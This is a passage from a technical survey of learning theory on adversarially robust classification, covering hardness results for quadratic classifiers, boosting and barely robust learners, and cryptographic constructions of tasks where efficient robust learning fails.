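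A different change, which is not in the paper, balances the list without this loss. It gives each input a second block of n coordinates, w, and replaces xᵀAx with xᵀAx − wᵀAw. Swapping the two blocks reverses the sign of this expression, so a negative test point at height −t is exactly as hard as a positive one at height t, and the list can contain n³/2 copies of each. For the Max-Cut matrices of the previous section, the largest value of −wᵀAw is easy to compute because it occurs when all coordinates of w are equal, so the hard part is still maximizing xᵀAx. The same counting then shows that the problem is hard for every constant below 1/3 on data with as many positive as negative points.

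Errors between 1/3 and 1/2 remain open. A learner can again return the classifier that the pairs determine and be wrong only on the test points, which are a third of the list. Giving the test points more weight does not help, because the pairs then carry less than two thirds of the weight, and a learner can break all of them with an error below 1/3. Once every pair is broken, the proof no longer restricts the classifier. Ruling out errors close to 1/2 would require a different way of forcing the boundary, in which a learner cannot break each constraint by misclassifying only half of its points.

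### A learner that does not report failure

The theorem for distributions and the statement about lists also involve different tasks. In the theorem, the algorithm must decide whether a perfect classifier exists or every quadratic classifier has robust error above ε. In the statement about lists, a perfect classifier exists by assumption, and the algorithm only has to output a classifier with robust error at most ε. Awasthi and colleagues claim that this is also impossible in polynomial time unless NP = RP.

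Their proof does not establish this second claim, because, as in the basic reduction, a learner that is allowed to assume a perfect classifier exists can compute z − xᵀAx from the pairs and return it.

Hardness proofs often reduce a decision problem to a learning problem by running the learner, measuring the error of the classifier it returns, and answering "yes" if the error is small. Here, measuring the error would require determining whether the classifier is robust at the test point, which is the original NP-hard problem.

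The proof therefore rules out only efficient learners that can check whether their output meets the target. The definition of learning that Awasthi and colleagues use does not require this ability, so the proof leaves open whether quadratic classifiers have an efficient weak learner under that definition at the full radius.

Even when a constant error rate is allowed, the hard part is thus still determining whether the classifier is robust at one particular point, as in the basic reduction.

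### A slightly smaller radius

The theorem assumes that the output must be robust at the same radius r at which a perfect classifier may exist. Reducing this required radius even modestly makes the data useless for the proof. In the previous section's example with r = 0.1 and β = 1, the classifier z − 2x₁x₂ failed at the test point, which has height 0.11.

Suppose the output only has to be robust at radius 0.09. The adversary can then lower the height to 0.02 but raise 2x₁x₂ only to 0.0162, so the classifier z − 2x₁x₂ is robust at the test point even though M is above β. A robust classifier therefore exists in both cases, and the learner's success gives no information about M. Making n³ copies of the point does not change this, because the classifier is robust at all of them.

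The pairs also stop determining the boundary, because their boxes no longer touch. For a radius loss of order √log n, the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues already achieves every error rate above zero, including every constant. Their theorem for constant error rates implies nothing about smaller losses.

### The distribution behind the theorem

One bad distribution is enough to rule out a distribution-free learner. The one used here is very unlike natural data. A third of the probability lies on a single input, or on a tiny cluster around it if the copies differ slightly. The remaining inputs come in pairs that differ by exactly 2r in every coordinate and have opposite labels.

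The midpoints must also be spread very widely relative to the radius, and the required spread grows with the number of pairs. For n = 10, the standard deviation of each x-coordinate must be of the order of n^(3/2) · 2n³, or about 63,000, times the radius, which is more than 6,000 when r = 0.1. The last coordinate, z, is quadratic in the others and is typically in the tens of millions, but the adversary can change it by at most 0.1.

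The theorem is just as strong as a worst-case result, but because of these features it gives no reason to expect the same hardness on, for example, Gaussian inputs without the planted pairs. A learner that works only for a limited family of distributions would not contradict the theorem, however low its error rate.

### Polynomials of higher degree

In their introduction, Awasthi and colleagues state hardness for polynomials "of degree 2 and higher", but their theorems cover only degree 2. Hardness does not automatically carry over to a larger class of classifiers, because if M is above β, every quadratic classifier fails on the list, but a classifier of degree 3 might succeed.

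The proof does extend, however, by a short argument that the paper omits. If a polynomial q of degree 3 gives a classifier with robust error below 1/3, each intact pair still forces q to be zero at the pair's midpoint. With enough intact pairs, q is zero on the whole surface z = xᵀAx, so q must be z − xᵀAx times a polynomial h of degree at most 1.

If M is above β, the box around the test point contains points on both sides of the surface. Since q must not be negative anywhere in that box, h has to change sign exactly where z − xᵀAx does. Then h would be zero on a curved piece of the surface, which is possible for a polynomial of degree 1 only if it is zero everywhere. In that case q would also be zero everywhere, and its classifier would label every point positive, including the negative points of the intact pairs.

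For degrees above 3, h can have z − xᵀAx as a factor, but the same two steps then apply to the quotient. Each round lowers the degree, so the process ends in the same contradiction. The only change needed is a longer list, because polynomials of higher degree have more coefficients. A polynomial of degree 3 has 364 coefficients when n = 10, so the 250 intact pairs at ε = 1/4 would not be enough. With n⁴ pairs and n⁴ copies of the test point, 2,500 pairs would stay intact. For any fixed degree d, n^(d+1) pairs and n^(d+1) copies are enough when n is large.

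Like the original theorem, this extension applies to algorithms that must decide whether a robust classifier exists. It does not settle whether higher-degree classifiers can be learned with some loss of radius.

### Learners that may output other classifiers

The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only learners that output quadratic classifiers. On the duplicated list, a learner without this restriction can reach zero robust error by storing the training points and giving each new input the label of the nearest one, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate.

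This nearest-neighbour rule works because the two points of a pair are exactly 2r apart and, with high probability, all other points with opposite labels are much farther apart. An adversary who moves a point by less than r therefore leaves it closer to its original position than to any point with the other label. The rule is robust on the whole list whether M is above or below β, so nothing about M can be inferred from its robustness. A random sample of polynomial size contains nearly all of the list, so the robust error on fresh inputs from this distribution is also close to zero.

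The nearest-neighbour rule does not work in general. If the inputs spread over a region of high dimension, most new inputs are far from every stored example unless the sample is exponentially large. But the labels on this list are easy to predict robustly, so the hardness comes entirely from requiring a quadratic classifier. The theorem therefore does not show that learning is hard when the learner may output any efficient classifier.

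For the same reason, boosting alone does not extend the basic reduction to weak learners. A vote among quadratic classifiers is usually not a quadratic classifier, so the boosted strong learner would be improper, and the basic reduction rules out only proper ones.

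## Boosting: when a weak robust learner yields a strong one

In ordinary learning, with no adversary, an algorithm that is only slightly better than chance can be turned into an accurate one. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1980s whether this was possible, as *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) recounts, and Robert Schapire's *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) proved that it is. The weak learner must have error at most 1/2 − θ on every distribution of inputs, where θ is a fixed positive number called the edge. Boosting runs this learner many times on reweighted data and combines the resulting classifiers.

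The method carries over to robust error almost unchanged, as long as the weak learner's robust error is below 1/2. (This is different from work such as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), which boosts learners that tolerate corrupted training data.)

### Reweighting and voting

Blum and colleagues give a boosting procedure for robust error. It starts with m training examples of equal weight. In every round, the algorithm draws a sample in proportion to the weights and runs the weak robust learner on it to get a classifier h. It then checks whether h labels each training example correctly at every point the adversary can reach. If so, it shrinks the example's weight by a fixed factor, and otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged. The next sample therefore contains more of the examples on which earlier classifiers failed. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs the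 majority vote of all T classifiers.

Suppose the weak learner has robust error at most 0.4 on every distribution, so θ = 0.1, and each round multiplies the weight of every robustly correct example by 2/3. At least 60% of the total weight shrinks in each round, so the total falls to at most 0.4 + 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.8 of its previous value. After T rounds, the total is at most m · 0.8^T. If at most half of the classifiers are robustly correct on an example, its weight has shrunk at most T/2 times and is still at least (2/3)^(T/2), or about 0.8165^T.

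This lower bound falls more slowly than the total weight. If such an example still existed after enough rounds, it would weigh more than the whole data set, which is impossible. For 10,000 examples, 452 rounds are enough. From then on, for each training example, more than half of the classifiers are robustly correct.

For a general edge θ, the factor is (1/2 − θ)/(1/2 + θ), and ln(m)/(2θ²) rounds are always enough. This simpler formula gives 461 rounds for 10,000 examples and an edge of 0.1. With a million examples it gives only 691, but halving the edge to 0.05 with 10,000 examples gives 1,843.

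The majority vote is then robust on all training examples. If more than half of the classifiers are correct at every point within r of x, they outvote the rest at whichever point the adversary picks. The adversary has to use the same perturbation against every classifier.

The converse is false, because a vote can be robust at x even if none of its members is. Suppose three classifiers each fail at only one point near x, and the three points are different. At each of these points the other two classifiers are correct, so the majority vote is correct everywhere near x.

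The weak learner may also fail with some probability, so the algorithm measures each new classifier's robust error on the weighted training set and calls the learner again if the error is too high. This test requires a known error bound. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) gives an algorithm for boosting ordinary learners when the bounds on several kinds of error are unknown, so it cannot use this test and instead needs a weak learner that rarely fails.

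### From the training set to fresh inputs

A vote that is robust on the training set could still fail on new inputs. In ordinary learning, a small VC dimension prevents this by limiting how many patterns of mistakes a class can produce, but it does not limit the patterns of robust mistakes. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows this with a class of VC dimension at most 1. The construction takes m points that are far apart and, for every subset of them, adds a classifier that errs at one spot near each point in the subset and nowhere else. No two classifiers err at the same spot, which keeps the VC dimension from exceeding 1, yet every pattern of robust mistakes on the m points occurs.

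The solution is sample compression. If the weak learner uses m₀ examples per call, T calls use at most k = m₀T of the m training examples. Those k examples, in the right order, are enough to rebuild the whole vote if the weak learner is deterministic. There are at most m^k such sequences, so there are at most m^k possible votes.

A vote with robust error above ε passes all of the m − k examples it did not use with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m − k), which is below e^(−ε(m − k)). Adding this up over all m^k candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, a vote with no robust mistakes on the training set has robust error at most

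(k ln m + ln(1/η)) / (m − k).

This calculation depends only on whether the vote passes or fails on an example, not on the perturbations themselves. The table assumes a failure probability η of 1% and a weak learner that uses 20 examples per call and has an edge of 0.1.

| Training examples m | Rounds T | Examples used k, at most | Bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 9,220 | above 1, so no guarantee |
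| 1,000,000 | 691 | 13,820 | 19.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 806 | 16,120 | 2.6% |

The 461-round vote therefore fits its 10,000 training examples, but this argument doesn't guarantee that it will do well on new ones. With enough data, the bound becomes as small as desired, because k grows only with the logarithm of m. According to Blum and colleagues, this requires roughly m₀/ε examples, up to squared logarithmic factors.

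### Voting without a weak robust learner

Montasser and colleagues also use boosting in the improper learner from the first section, which works for every class of finite VC dimension, but they do not assume that a weak robust learner exists. For each small subset of the training data, of size proportional to the VC dimension d, their algorithm finds a member of the class that is robust on that subset. It then adds every point the adversary can reach to the training set. There may be infinitely many of these points, so the algorithm groups two points together if each of its classifiers gives both the same label.

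Boosting then reduces the ordinary error on this extended set. Standard PAC learning theory guarantees that, for every weighting of the perturbed points, at least one of the classifiers has ordinary error below 1/3. The final vote is correct at every perturbed point, even though the individual classifiers need not be robust on most of the examples. This is how the vote can succeed on classes where every proper learner fails.

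The method needs a lot of data and computation. The number of examples it needs grows with the product of the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension after inputs and classifiers swap roles. In the worst case, d* is 2^(d+1) − 1, although for halfspaces it is close to d. The number of classifiers the algorithm trains grows like the d-th power of the number of examples.

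Two papers from 2026 avoid the need for exponentially many examples by replacing boosting with bagging, in which the classifiers train independently on random subsets of the data. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) takes a majority vote of about d* classifiers. Each is a member of the class that makes the fewest robust mistakes on its own random subset. The number of examples needed grows only linearly with d. Montasser also proves that, for some classes, any algorithm that trains fewer than d* classifiers in this way has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has.

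Boosting a weak robust learner avoids this problem, because it needs only about ln(m)/(2θ²) calls to the learner for any class. But the learner must meet a stronger requirement than Montasser's training step. Its output has to be robust on most new inputs, whereas the training step only minimizes robust mistakes on the sample.

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) keep each of the m training examples with probability 1/2 and, in the realizable case, train a classifier that is robust on the examples kept. The idealized algorithm takes a vote of the classifiers trained on all 2^m possible subsets. To bound its error, they leave out one example at a time and count the examples, q in total, on which the vote built from the remaining data fails. For each of these q examples, they fix one perturbed point where the vote is wrong.

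A classifier whose subset includes the example must be correct at that point, so a mistake there means the subset did not include the example. A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of mistake patterns on q points, so q is at most 60d by a counting argument. For d = 10 and 60,000 examples, the expected robust error is then at most 1%.

Hanneke and Shaeiri show that, with an extra averaging step, (d + ln(1/η))/ε examples are enough for robust error ε, up to a constant factor. This matches the number needed for ordinary PAC learning, and it holds for every possible adversary. For classes whose VC dimension is polynomial in n, strong robust learning therefore needs at most polynomially many examples in the realizable case, provided the learner may be improper. If weak robust learning is possible in polynomial time in this setting and strong robust learning is not, the difference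 must come from computation.

### More than two labels

With ten labels, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so an error just below 1/2 is much better than chance. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) therefore requires less of the weak learner. It pairs each example with each of its wrong labels. A classifier gets a loss of 1 on a pair if the adversary can make it output that wrong label, −1 if it is robustly correct on the example, and 0 otherwise. For every weighting of the pairs, the weak learner's weighted average loss must be below zero by a fixed margin.

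Suppose a classifier with ten classes is robustly correct on only 30% of the images. On the other 70%, the adversary can reach two of the nine wrong labels on average. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.7 · 2/9 − 0.3, or about −0.14, so the classifier passes under this weighting even though its robust error is 0.7.

Boosting produces a set of classifiers that vote on the label, possibly with different weights, as in standard boosting. For each training example, the robustly correct classifiers have more votes than those the adversary can push to any one wrong label. The correct label therefore gets the most votes at every perturbation of that example.

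Checking this condition requires a separate attack for each wrong label, so Abernethy and colleagues also give a simpler version with one attack per example. That version again requires a robust error below 1/2.

Their experiments use a practical approximation of the algorithm, in which small neural networks train one after another, each starting from the previous one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a single large network with adversarial training classified 46% of test images correctly under attack at a radius of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. An ensemble of five smaller networks reached 47.4%, and an ensemble of five even smaller networks reached 45.6%. On ImageNet, a larger image set, the single network scored 11% at the same radius, and the two ensembles scored 14% and 12.2%. Abernethy and colleagues also report much shorter training times for the ensembles.

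These gains are small compared with the perfect robust accuracy that the theorem guarantees on the training set. But the theorem assumes a learner that succeeds on every weighting, and five rounds are very few. Even with two labels and an edge of 0.1, the formula above gives 541 rounds for 50,000 training images.

### When hardness carries over to weak learning

Suppose no efficient algorithm can learn a certain class to a robust error near zero. Then none can learn it to a robust error of 0.4 either, because boosting could turn an efficient learner with that error into a strong one with polynomially many calls. The same holds for every constant error below 1/2, and even for 1/2 − 1/n, because boosting then takes n² ln(m)/2 rounds, which is still polynomial. This argument works only for distribution-free, realizable and improper learning, and it requires a way to check robustness.

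The weak learner has to be distribution-free because boosting changes the distribution. After some rounds, most of the weight may lie on a few unusual examples, and a learner with a guarantee only for Gaussian inputs could perform arbitrarily badly on them. A task with one fixed distribution can therefore be easy to learn to error 0.4 but hard to learn to error near zero.

Realizability keeps the task possible under reweighting, because a classifier with no robust mistakes on the data has none under any weighting. Without such a classifier, reweighting can remove the edge. In the first section's five-point example with r = 2, the best threshold has robust error 1/5 under equal weights, but no classifier is robust at both 4 and 7. If boosting puts half the weight on each of these points, every classifier has robust error at least 1/2.

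To deal with this, Montasser and colleagues first find a largest subset of the training examples on which some member of the class is perfectly robust, then boost only on that subset. Finding the subset may take a lot of computing time.

The learner must be improper because the vote usually lies outside the class. On a line, for example, the quadratics x(10 − x), (x − 1)(2 − x) and (x − 4)(5 − x) are positive between 0 and 10, between 1 and 2, and between 4 and 5, respectively. Their majority vote is positive only between 1 and 2 and between 4 and 5, so it changes sign four times, while a quadratic can change sign at most twice.

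The basic reduction of Awasthi and colleagues covers only proper learners, so boosting a weak learner for quadratic classifiers would not contradict it. They therefore needed a separate construction for constant error rates.

Boosting must determine on which training examples each new classifier is robust. This check matters only for computational hardness, since a learner with unlimited computing time can always carry it out. Halfspaces have a simple formula for it, but the check is NP-hard for quadratic classifiers and can be just as hard for an arbitrary efficient classifier.

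An approximate attack with radius loss γ, like the one for quadratic classifiers in the second section, can replace the exact check. If the classifier is robust at radius r on an example, the attack finds no perturbation that causes an error, so it certifies robustness at radius r/γ. Boosting can then count certified examples as correct, but the final vote is guaranteed to be robust only at radius r/γ.

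Some hardness proofs don't require checking robustness. In the copied-bits construction of Gourdeau and colleagues from the first section, the adversary can flip the extra bit that reveals the label, so we can set this bit to zero on every input before running a robust classifier. This gives an ordinary classifier for the original problem, with ordinary error at most the robust error.

A robust learner with error 0.4 would thus give a weak learner for the original problem, which Schapire's theorem would turn into a strong learner in the ordinary setting, where there is no attack. If the original class is hard to learn in the ordinary PAC sense, robust learning on the copied inputs is hard at every constant error below 1/2. This holds for improper learners too, but still only for distribution-free ones.

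### Below one half: barely robust learners

Voting fails if each classifier is robust on only 10% of inputs, because the other 90% of the votes may all be wrong at the same point. Instead of voting, Blum and colleagues use classifiers that may abstain, which lets them start from a much weaker learner, provided its ordinary error is low.

Their exact definition of a barely robust learner has three parameters, which are a robust share β, an ordinary error ε′ and a failure probability η. Take any distribution on which the target c has robust error zero at radius r. With probability at least 1 − η, the learner's output h must satisfy two conditions:

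- For a random input x, the probability that h gives the same label to x and to every input that shares a possible perturbation with x is at least β.
- The probability that h(x) differs from c(x) is at most ε′.

Two inputs share a perturbation if the adversary can move both to the same point. For norm balls of radius r, the inputs that share a perturbation with x are exactly those within 2r of x.

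To classify a point z, which the adversary may have chosen, the algorithm looks at all inputs within r of z. If h gives them all the same label, the algorithm outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains. The original input x is within r of z, so the adversary can force an abstention but never a label other than h(x). If h is constant within 2r of x, the adversary can't force an abstention either, because every input within r of z is within 2r of x.

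The algorithm, β-RoBoost, calls the barely robust learner repeatedly. After each call it draws new examples, keeps only those on which the adversary can make every classifier so far abstain, and trains the next classifier on them. The final classifier is a cascade that runs these classifiers in order and outputs the first answer that is not an abstention.

For the five points in the first section, with r = 1, the first classifier could be the threshold 5.5. It is constant within distance 2 of the points 1, 2 and 9, so only 4 and 7 remain. The threshold 6.5 then covers 4, and the threshold 4.5 covers 7. The table shows how the cascade classifies three perturbed points.

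| The adversary's move | Inputs within 1 of the new point | Threshold 5.5 | Threshold 6.5 | Threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 | negative | not asked | not asked |
| 4 to 5 | 4 to 6 | abstains | negative | not asked |
| 7 to 6 | 5 to 7 | abstains | abstains | positive |

The threshold 5.5 is robust at radius 1 by itself, so this example only illustrates the steps. The cascade is useful when no single classifier is robust on most inputs.

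After t rounds, the share of inputs on which no classifier is robust enough is at most (1 − β)^t. Wrong answers on natural inputs add at most ε′ to the error in the first round, ε′(1 − β) in the second, and so on, for a total of at most ε′/β. The robust error of the cascade is therefore at most ε′/β + (1 − β)^T. Blum and colleagues set ε′ = βε/2 and T = ln(2/ε)/β, which makes each term at most ε/2.

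With β = 10%, about 30 calls to the learner are enough to reach 90% robust accuracy. But the learner's ordinary error must be at most 0.5% in every round, including the later rounds that contain only the inputs on which all earlier classifiers failed. The algorithm also needs up to 4T/ε times as many examples as a single call, or up to 1,200 times as many here.

Combining both methods relaxes the requirement on ordinary error. β-RoBoost first reduces the robust error to 1/3, and boosting by majority vote then reduces it further. The learner's ordinary error can be as high as β/6, or about 1.7% for β = 10%, regardless of the target robust error.

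Blum and colleagues leave open whether the ordinary error has to shrink with β, and ask whether an ordinary error of 1/2 might be enough. An error above 1/2 isn't enough, because a classifier that always predicts the more common label would then qualify, even for classes that no algorithm can learn robustly.

Counting calls also leaves out some of the computing time. For every new input, the cascade may have to check whether a classifier is constant on a whole ball. For quadratic classifiers this check is again NP-hard, so an efficient barely robust learner does not automatically give an efficient strong one.

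For neural networks, Blum and colleagues suggest adversarially training a network at radius 2r, removing the training images on which it is robust at that radius, and training the next network on the rest. At the time, the best robust accuracy on a public ImageNet leaderboard was about 38%, which is too low for a majority vote. They leave open whether adversarial training would keep making progress as the remaining images get harder.

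### Why the radius has to double

Boosting requires the weak learner to be robust at radius 2r, although the final classifier has to be robust only at r. Blum and colleagues show that every strong robust learner can meet this requirement. Suppose a classifier has robust error ε at radius r, with ε below 1/4. A new classifier labels as positive every point within 2r of an input where the old one is robustly positive, and labels all other points negative. It is constant within 2r of each of these positive inputs, and its ordinary error is at most 2ε. A second new classifier does the same for the negative label. The classifier for the more common label has a robust share β of at least (1 − ε)/2.

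In the five-point example, this construction turns the threshold 5.5 into the thresholds 4.5 and 6.5, which also completed the cascade. If computing time does not matter, strong robust learning at radius r and barely robust learning at radius 2r are therefore possible for exactly the same classes.

This equivalence would fail if the barely robust learner only had to be robust at radius r. Blum and colleagues prove this with infinitely many separate groups of three points. Each group has a positive point, a negative point and a point between them that the adversary can reach from both. The class contains every classifier that labels the outer points correctly and the middle points arbitrarily. For the target to be perfectly robust, only one outer point in each group can have positive probability, and the middle point must share its label.

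A learner that ignores the data and tosses a coin for each middle point has zero ordinary error and is robust on half of the inputs on average. But no strong robust learner exists. When the probability is spread over far more groups than there are examples, any learner lacks information about the correct middle label in most groups, so its robust error is close to 1/2.

The proof has a small gap. The definition requires a robust share of at least β with high probability, but the coin-tossing learner achieves 1/2 only on average. For instance, if all the probability lies on one input, the learner fails half the time. For any β below 1/2, such as 0.49, we can fix this by having the learner use the correct middle label in groups it has seen and toss coins only for the rest. With enough examples, each unseen group has so little probability that the coin tosses average out, and the robust share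 exceeds β with high probability.

Robustness at 2r rules out this learner because the two outer points in a group share a perturbation. A classifier that is robust at 2r has to give both points the same label, and the correct label depends on which of them can occur. Without an example from that group, the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess counts as an ordinary mistake.

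## Tasks on which no efficient learner beats guessing

The hardness proofs for quadratic classifiers leave open whether an efficient learner could succeed by outputting some other kind of classifier. Several groups have built tasks on which allowing other kinds doesn't help. In each task, ordinary learning is easy and a robust classifier exists. But once an adversary can alter the input, no efficient learner beats a coin toss by at least 1/n^c for any constant c, where n is the input size.

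### Writing the label into the input

In a small version of the copied-bits construction from the first section, a rule f gives every n-bit word w a label, 0 or 1. The input is w written three times, followed by f(w). For example, if w = 101 and f(w) = 1, the input is 1011011011. The adversary may flip one bit.

A classifier that reads the last bit has ordinary error 0 but robust error 1. A classifier that takes the majority of the three copies of each bit and then computes f has robust error 0.

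If a classifier has robust error ε on these inputs, we can use it to predict f on new words with ordinary error at most ε by setting the last bit to 0 before applying it, as the previous section explained. With quadratic classifiers, a learner could avoid the difficulty by giving up on a single test point, but no such point exists here because every word poses the same problem.

How large an error this excludes depends on f. The strongest choice is a pseudorandom function, a rule F_k that is fast to compute with a secret key k. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish F_k from a table of coin tosses, even if it can query the function at words of its choice. A predictor that was right on 51% of new words would distinguish them, since nobody can predict fresh coin tosses more than half the time. So no efficient learner can reach a robust error of 0.49, or any error noticeably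 below 1/2.

Boosting led to a similar conclusion in the previous section, but only for distribution-free learners. The argument from pseudorandom functions works even for learners designed for uniformly random words.

The learner has enough data. A 128-bit key allows 2^128 possible rules, and by the standard bound for finite classes, about 9,300 examples are enough to reach 1% error with 99% confidence. A learner with unlimited time could try every key and keep one that fits the examples.

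### Random strings and generated strings

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds a classification task from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. One class consists of truly random strings, and the other consists of seeds followed by the generator's output.

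They use the generator of Blum, Blum and Shub, which works modulo the product N of two large primes. It starts from a square modulo N, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 7 · 11 = 77 and the starting value 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the output begins 1100. Anyone who knows the two primes can take these roots quickly, recompute the output from the starting value and check whether a given string matches it.

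Efficiently distinguishing the two classes without the primes would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that no efficient algorithm can recognize squares modulo N without knowing the factors of N. If the assumption holds, every efficient learner has accuracy close to chance for some choice of the primes. Adding the label as an extra coordinate makes ordinary learning easy, but the same limit still applies to robust accuracy.

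A robust classifier exists because generated strings are rare. A 100-bit seed gives at most 2^100 generated strings. If each string has 1,000 bits, a random string lies within 200 bit flips of a generated one with probability below 2^−178. A classifier that labels a string "generated" if it is within 100 flips of a generated string, and "random" otherwise, therefore remains correct after any 100 flips on nearly every input.

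Bubeck, Lee and colleagues claim that such a classifier is also efficient if it is given the primes. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that this is true only for a constant number of flips. The primes give a fast test for unaltered strings, so to handle flips, the classifier has to undo every combination of flips and run the test on each result. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are 1,000 ways to flip one bit, about 166 million ways to flip three and more than 10²³ ways to flip ten. Whether a faster method exists appears to depend on open questions in number theory.

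This gap matters because a learner cannot output an efficient robust classifier if none exists, and its failure would then not show that learning is hard. Degwekar and colleagues also build tasks that provably have no efficient robust classifier. They use a function that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing. A random function has this property, so they need no cryptographic assumption.

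### Tolerating an eighth of the bits

Degwekar and colleagues use an error-correcting code to get an efficient classifier that withstands many flips. Such a code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. They draw a random word x and encode the pair (x, F_k(x)) for class 0 or (x, 1 − F_k(x)) for class 1. They then put the class label in front of the encoded pair, which has m bits, with m proportional to n.

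A classifier that knows the key k can decode the pair, compute F_k(x) and check whether the second entry matches, even after any m/8 flips. If the adversary merely sets the front bit to 0, deciding the class amounts to predicting F_k(x), so no efficiently learned classifier has accuracy noticeably above 1/2. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, since cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from them.

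Giving up some of the radius does not help the learner in this task. If m is 8,000, there is an efficient classifier that withstands 1,000 flips, but no efficient learner can find one that withstands even a single flip. For quadratic classifiers, by contrast, a radius loss of order √log n was enough for efficient learning with any allowed error.

The attack is also very simple, because the adversary uses the same rule on every input and does not need to know the classifier. Degwekar and colleagues build both properties into their definition of hardness. By contrast, the definition of robust error in this reference counts an input as a mistake if a damaging perturbation exists, even if nobody could find it.

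They note that better codes can raise the tolerance from an eighth of the bits to nearly a quarter. The tolerance could approach one half with a longer output from the pseudorandom function and a decoder that returns several candidates, but they do not write out this version.

### Assuming only a hard learning problem

The general construction of Gourdeau and colleagues uses 2k + 1 copies of each bit against an adversary who flips k bits. It assumes only that some class is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. The existence of one-way functions implies this assumption, but researchers believe that the converse does not hold.

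The theorem therefore rules out efficient robust learning at exactly the error rates that efficient learners cannot reach on the original class. If they cannot reach an error of 1% on that class, the theorem directly implies only that they cannot reach a robust error of 1% on the copied inputs. Extending this to every constant error rate below 1/2 requires the boosting argument from the previous section.

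The result holds under both definitions of robust error, because k flips never change the true label on these inputs.

Copying protects a message inefficiently, because the adversary can flip at most about 1/(2n) of the bits. For n = 1,000 and k = 100, the copied input has 201,001 bits, so the adversary's 100 flips are 0.05% of it. Gourdeau and colleagues note that a standard family of codes needs only about n + k log n bits. That is roughly 2,000 bits here, so 100 flips would be 5% of the input. In either version, a learner with unlimited time needs a number of examples that does not depend on k.

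| Task | Assumption | Flips an efficient robust classifier withstands | Robust error out of reach for efficient learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or generated strings | quadratic residuosity | a constant number | noticeably below 1/2, for some choice of primes |
| Pseudorandom function in an m-bit code | one-way functions exist | m/8 | noticeably below 1/2 |
| n-bit words copied 2k + 1 times | some class is hard to learn | k | any error that is hard for that class |

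### A task without a planted label

A learner could delete the planted label, but the remaining task would be hard even without an adversary. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty in their version comes from the pseudorandom function, not the perturbations, so they give another task in which the perturbations make learning hard.

One task uses a linear code, a set of bit strings that contains the bitwise sum modulo 2 of any two of its members. One class consists of random codewords of length 8n, and the other of codewords with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, Gaussian elimination finds the whole code, so an ordinary learner can classify every clean input correctly and generate new ones.

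The adversary flips a few random bits. The hardness proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish noisy codewords of a random linear code from random strings. A random string remains random when every bit is flipped, so under this assumption an efficient learner cannot tell the two classes apart, and its accuracy is again at most negligibly above 1/2.

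The robust classifier uses n secret checks. Each check adds up t particular bits modulo 2, where t is odd. Every check gives 0 on a codeword and 1 on a flipped codeword. Each bit appears in at most t checks, so the adversary changes at most t results by flipping one bit.

For n = 3,600, the formulas in the paper give t = 19 and a tolerance of 60 flips. These flips change at most 60 · 19 = 1,140 of the 3,600 results. A codeword therefore fails at most 1,140 checks, while a flipped codeword fails at least 2,460, and a cutoff of 1,800 separates them. The paper prints a cutoff of n, which no input can exceed because there are only n checks, but n/2 works. (The numbers only illustrate the counting, as a code this small is easy to break.)

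A smaller radius can help the learner in this task. If the adversary can flip only about log n bits, the classifier can test random selections of positions against the code until it finds one without flips, which takes polynomial time. The robust classifier withstands about √n flips, so reducing the radius by a factor of about √n/log n makes the task easy. Degwekar and colleagues also give a version based on lattices, which uses larger numbers instead of bits and limits how far the adversary can change each one.

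### Two classes that look Gaussian

The idea of planting the label in the input comes from an earlier paper about real-valued inputs, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018). The paper begins with two distributions on the real line that share many moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) with a standard Gaussian. The table shows a small case.

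| Distribution | x | x² | x³ | x⁴ | x⁵ | x⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| −1 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 with probability 2/3, −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The two discrete distributions share no points, but a learner that computes only the first three moments cannot tell them apart. With m points in one distribution and m + 1 in the other, both match at least the first 2m − 1 moments. As m grows, the points lie closer together, and the smallest distance between points of different distributions is of order 1/√m. Adding a little Gaussian noise turns the points into narrow bumps that still hardly overlap.

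To hide this pattern, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn choose k random perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space. Along each one, inputs in one class follow the first distribution and inputs in the other follow the second. In all remaining directions, both classes are plain Gaussian.

A classifier that knows the k directions can check which set of bumps contains most of the input's k coordinates. Inputs from different classes differ by about 1/√m along most of these directions, so the distance between them is of order √(k/m). The proof allows k/m to be at most about log d/log m. If m = d^γ for a small constant γ, a robust classifier therefore exists at a radius of order 1/√γ. This radius can be any constant, but it is small compared with the length of a typical input, which is about √d.

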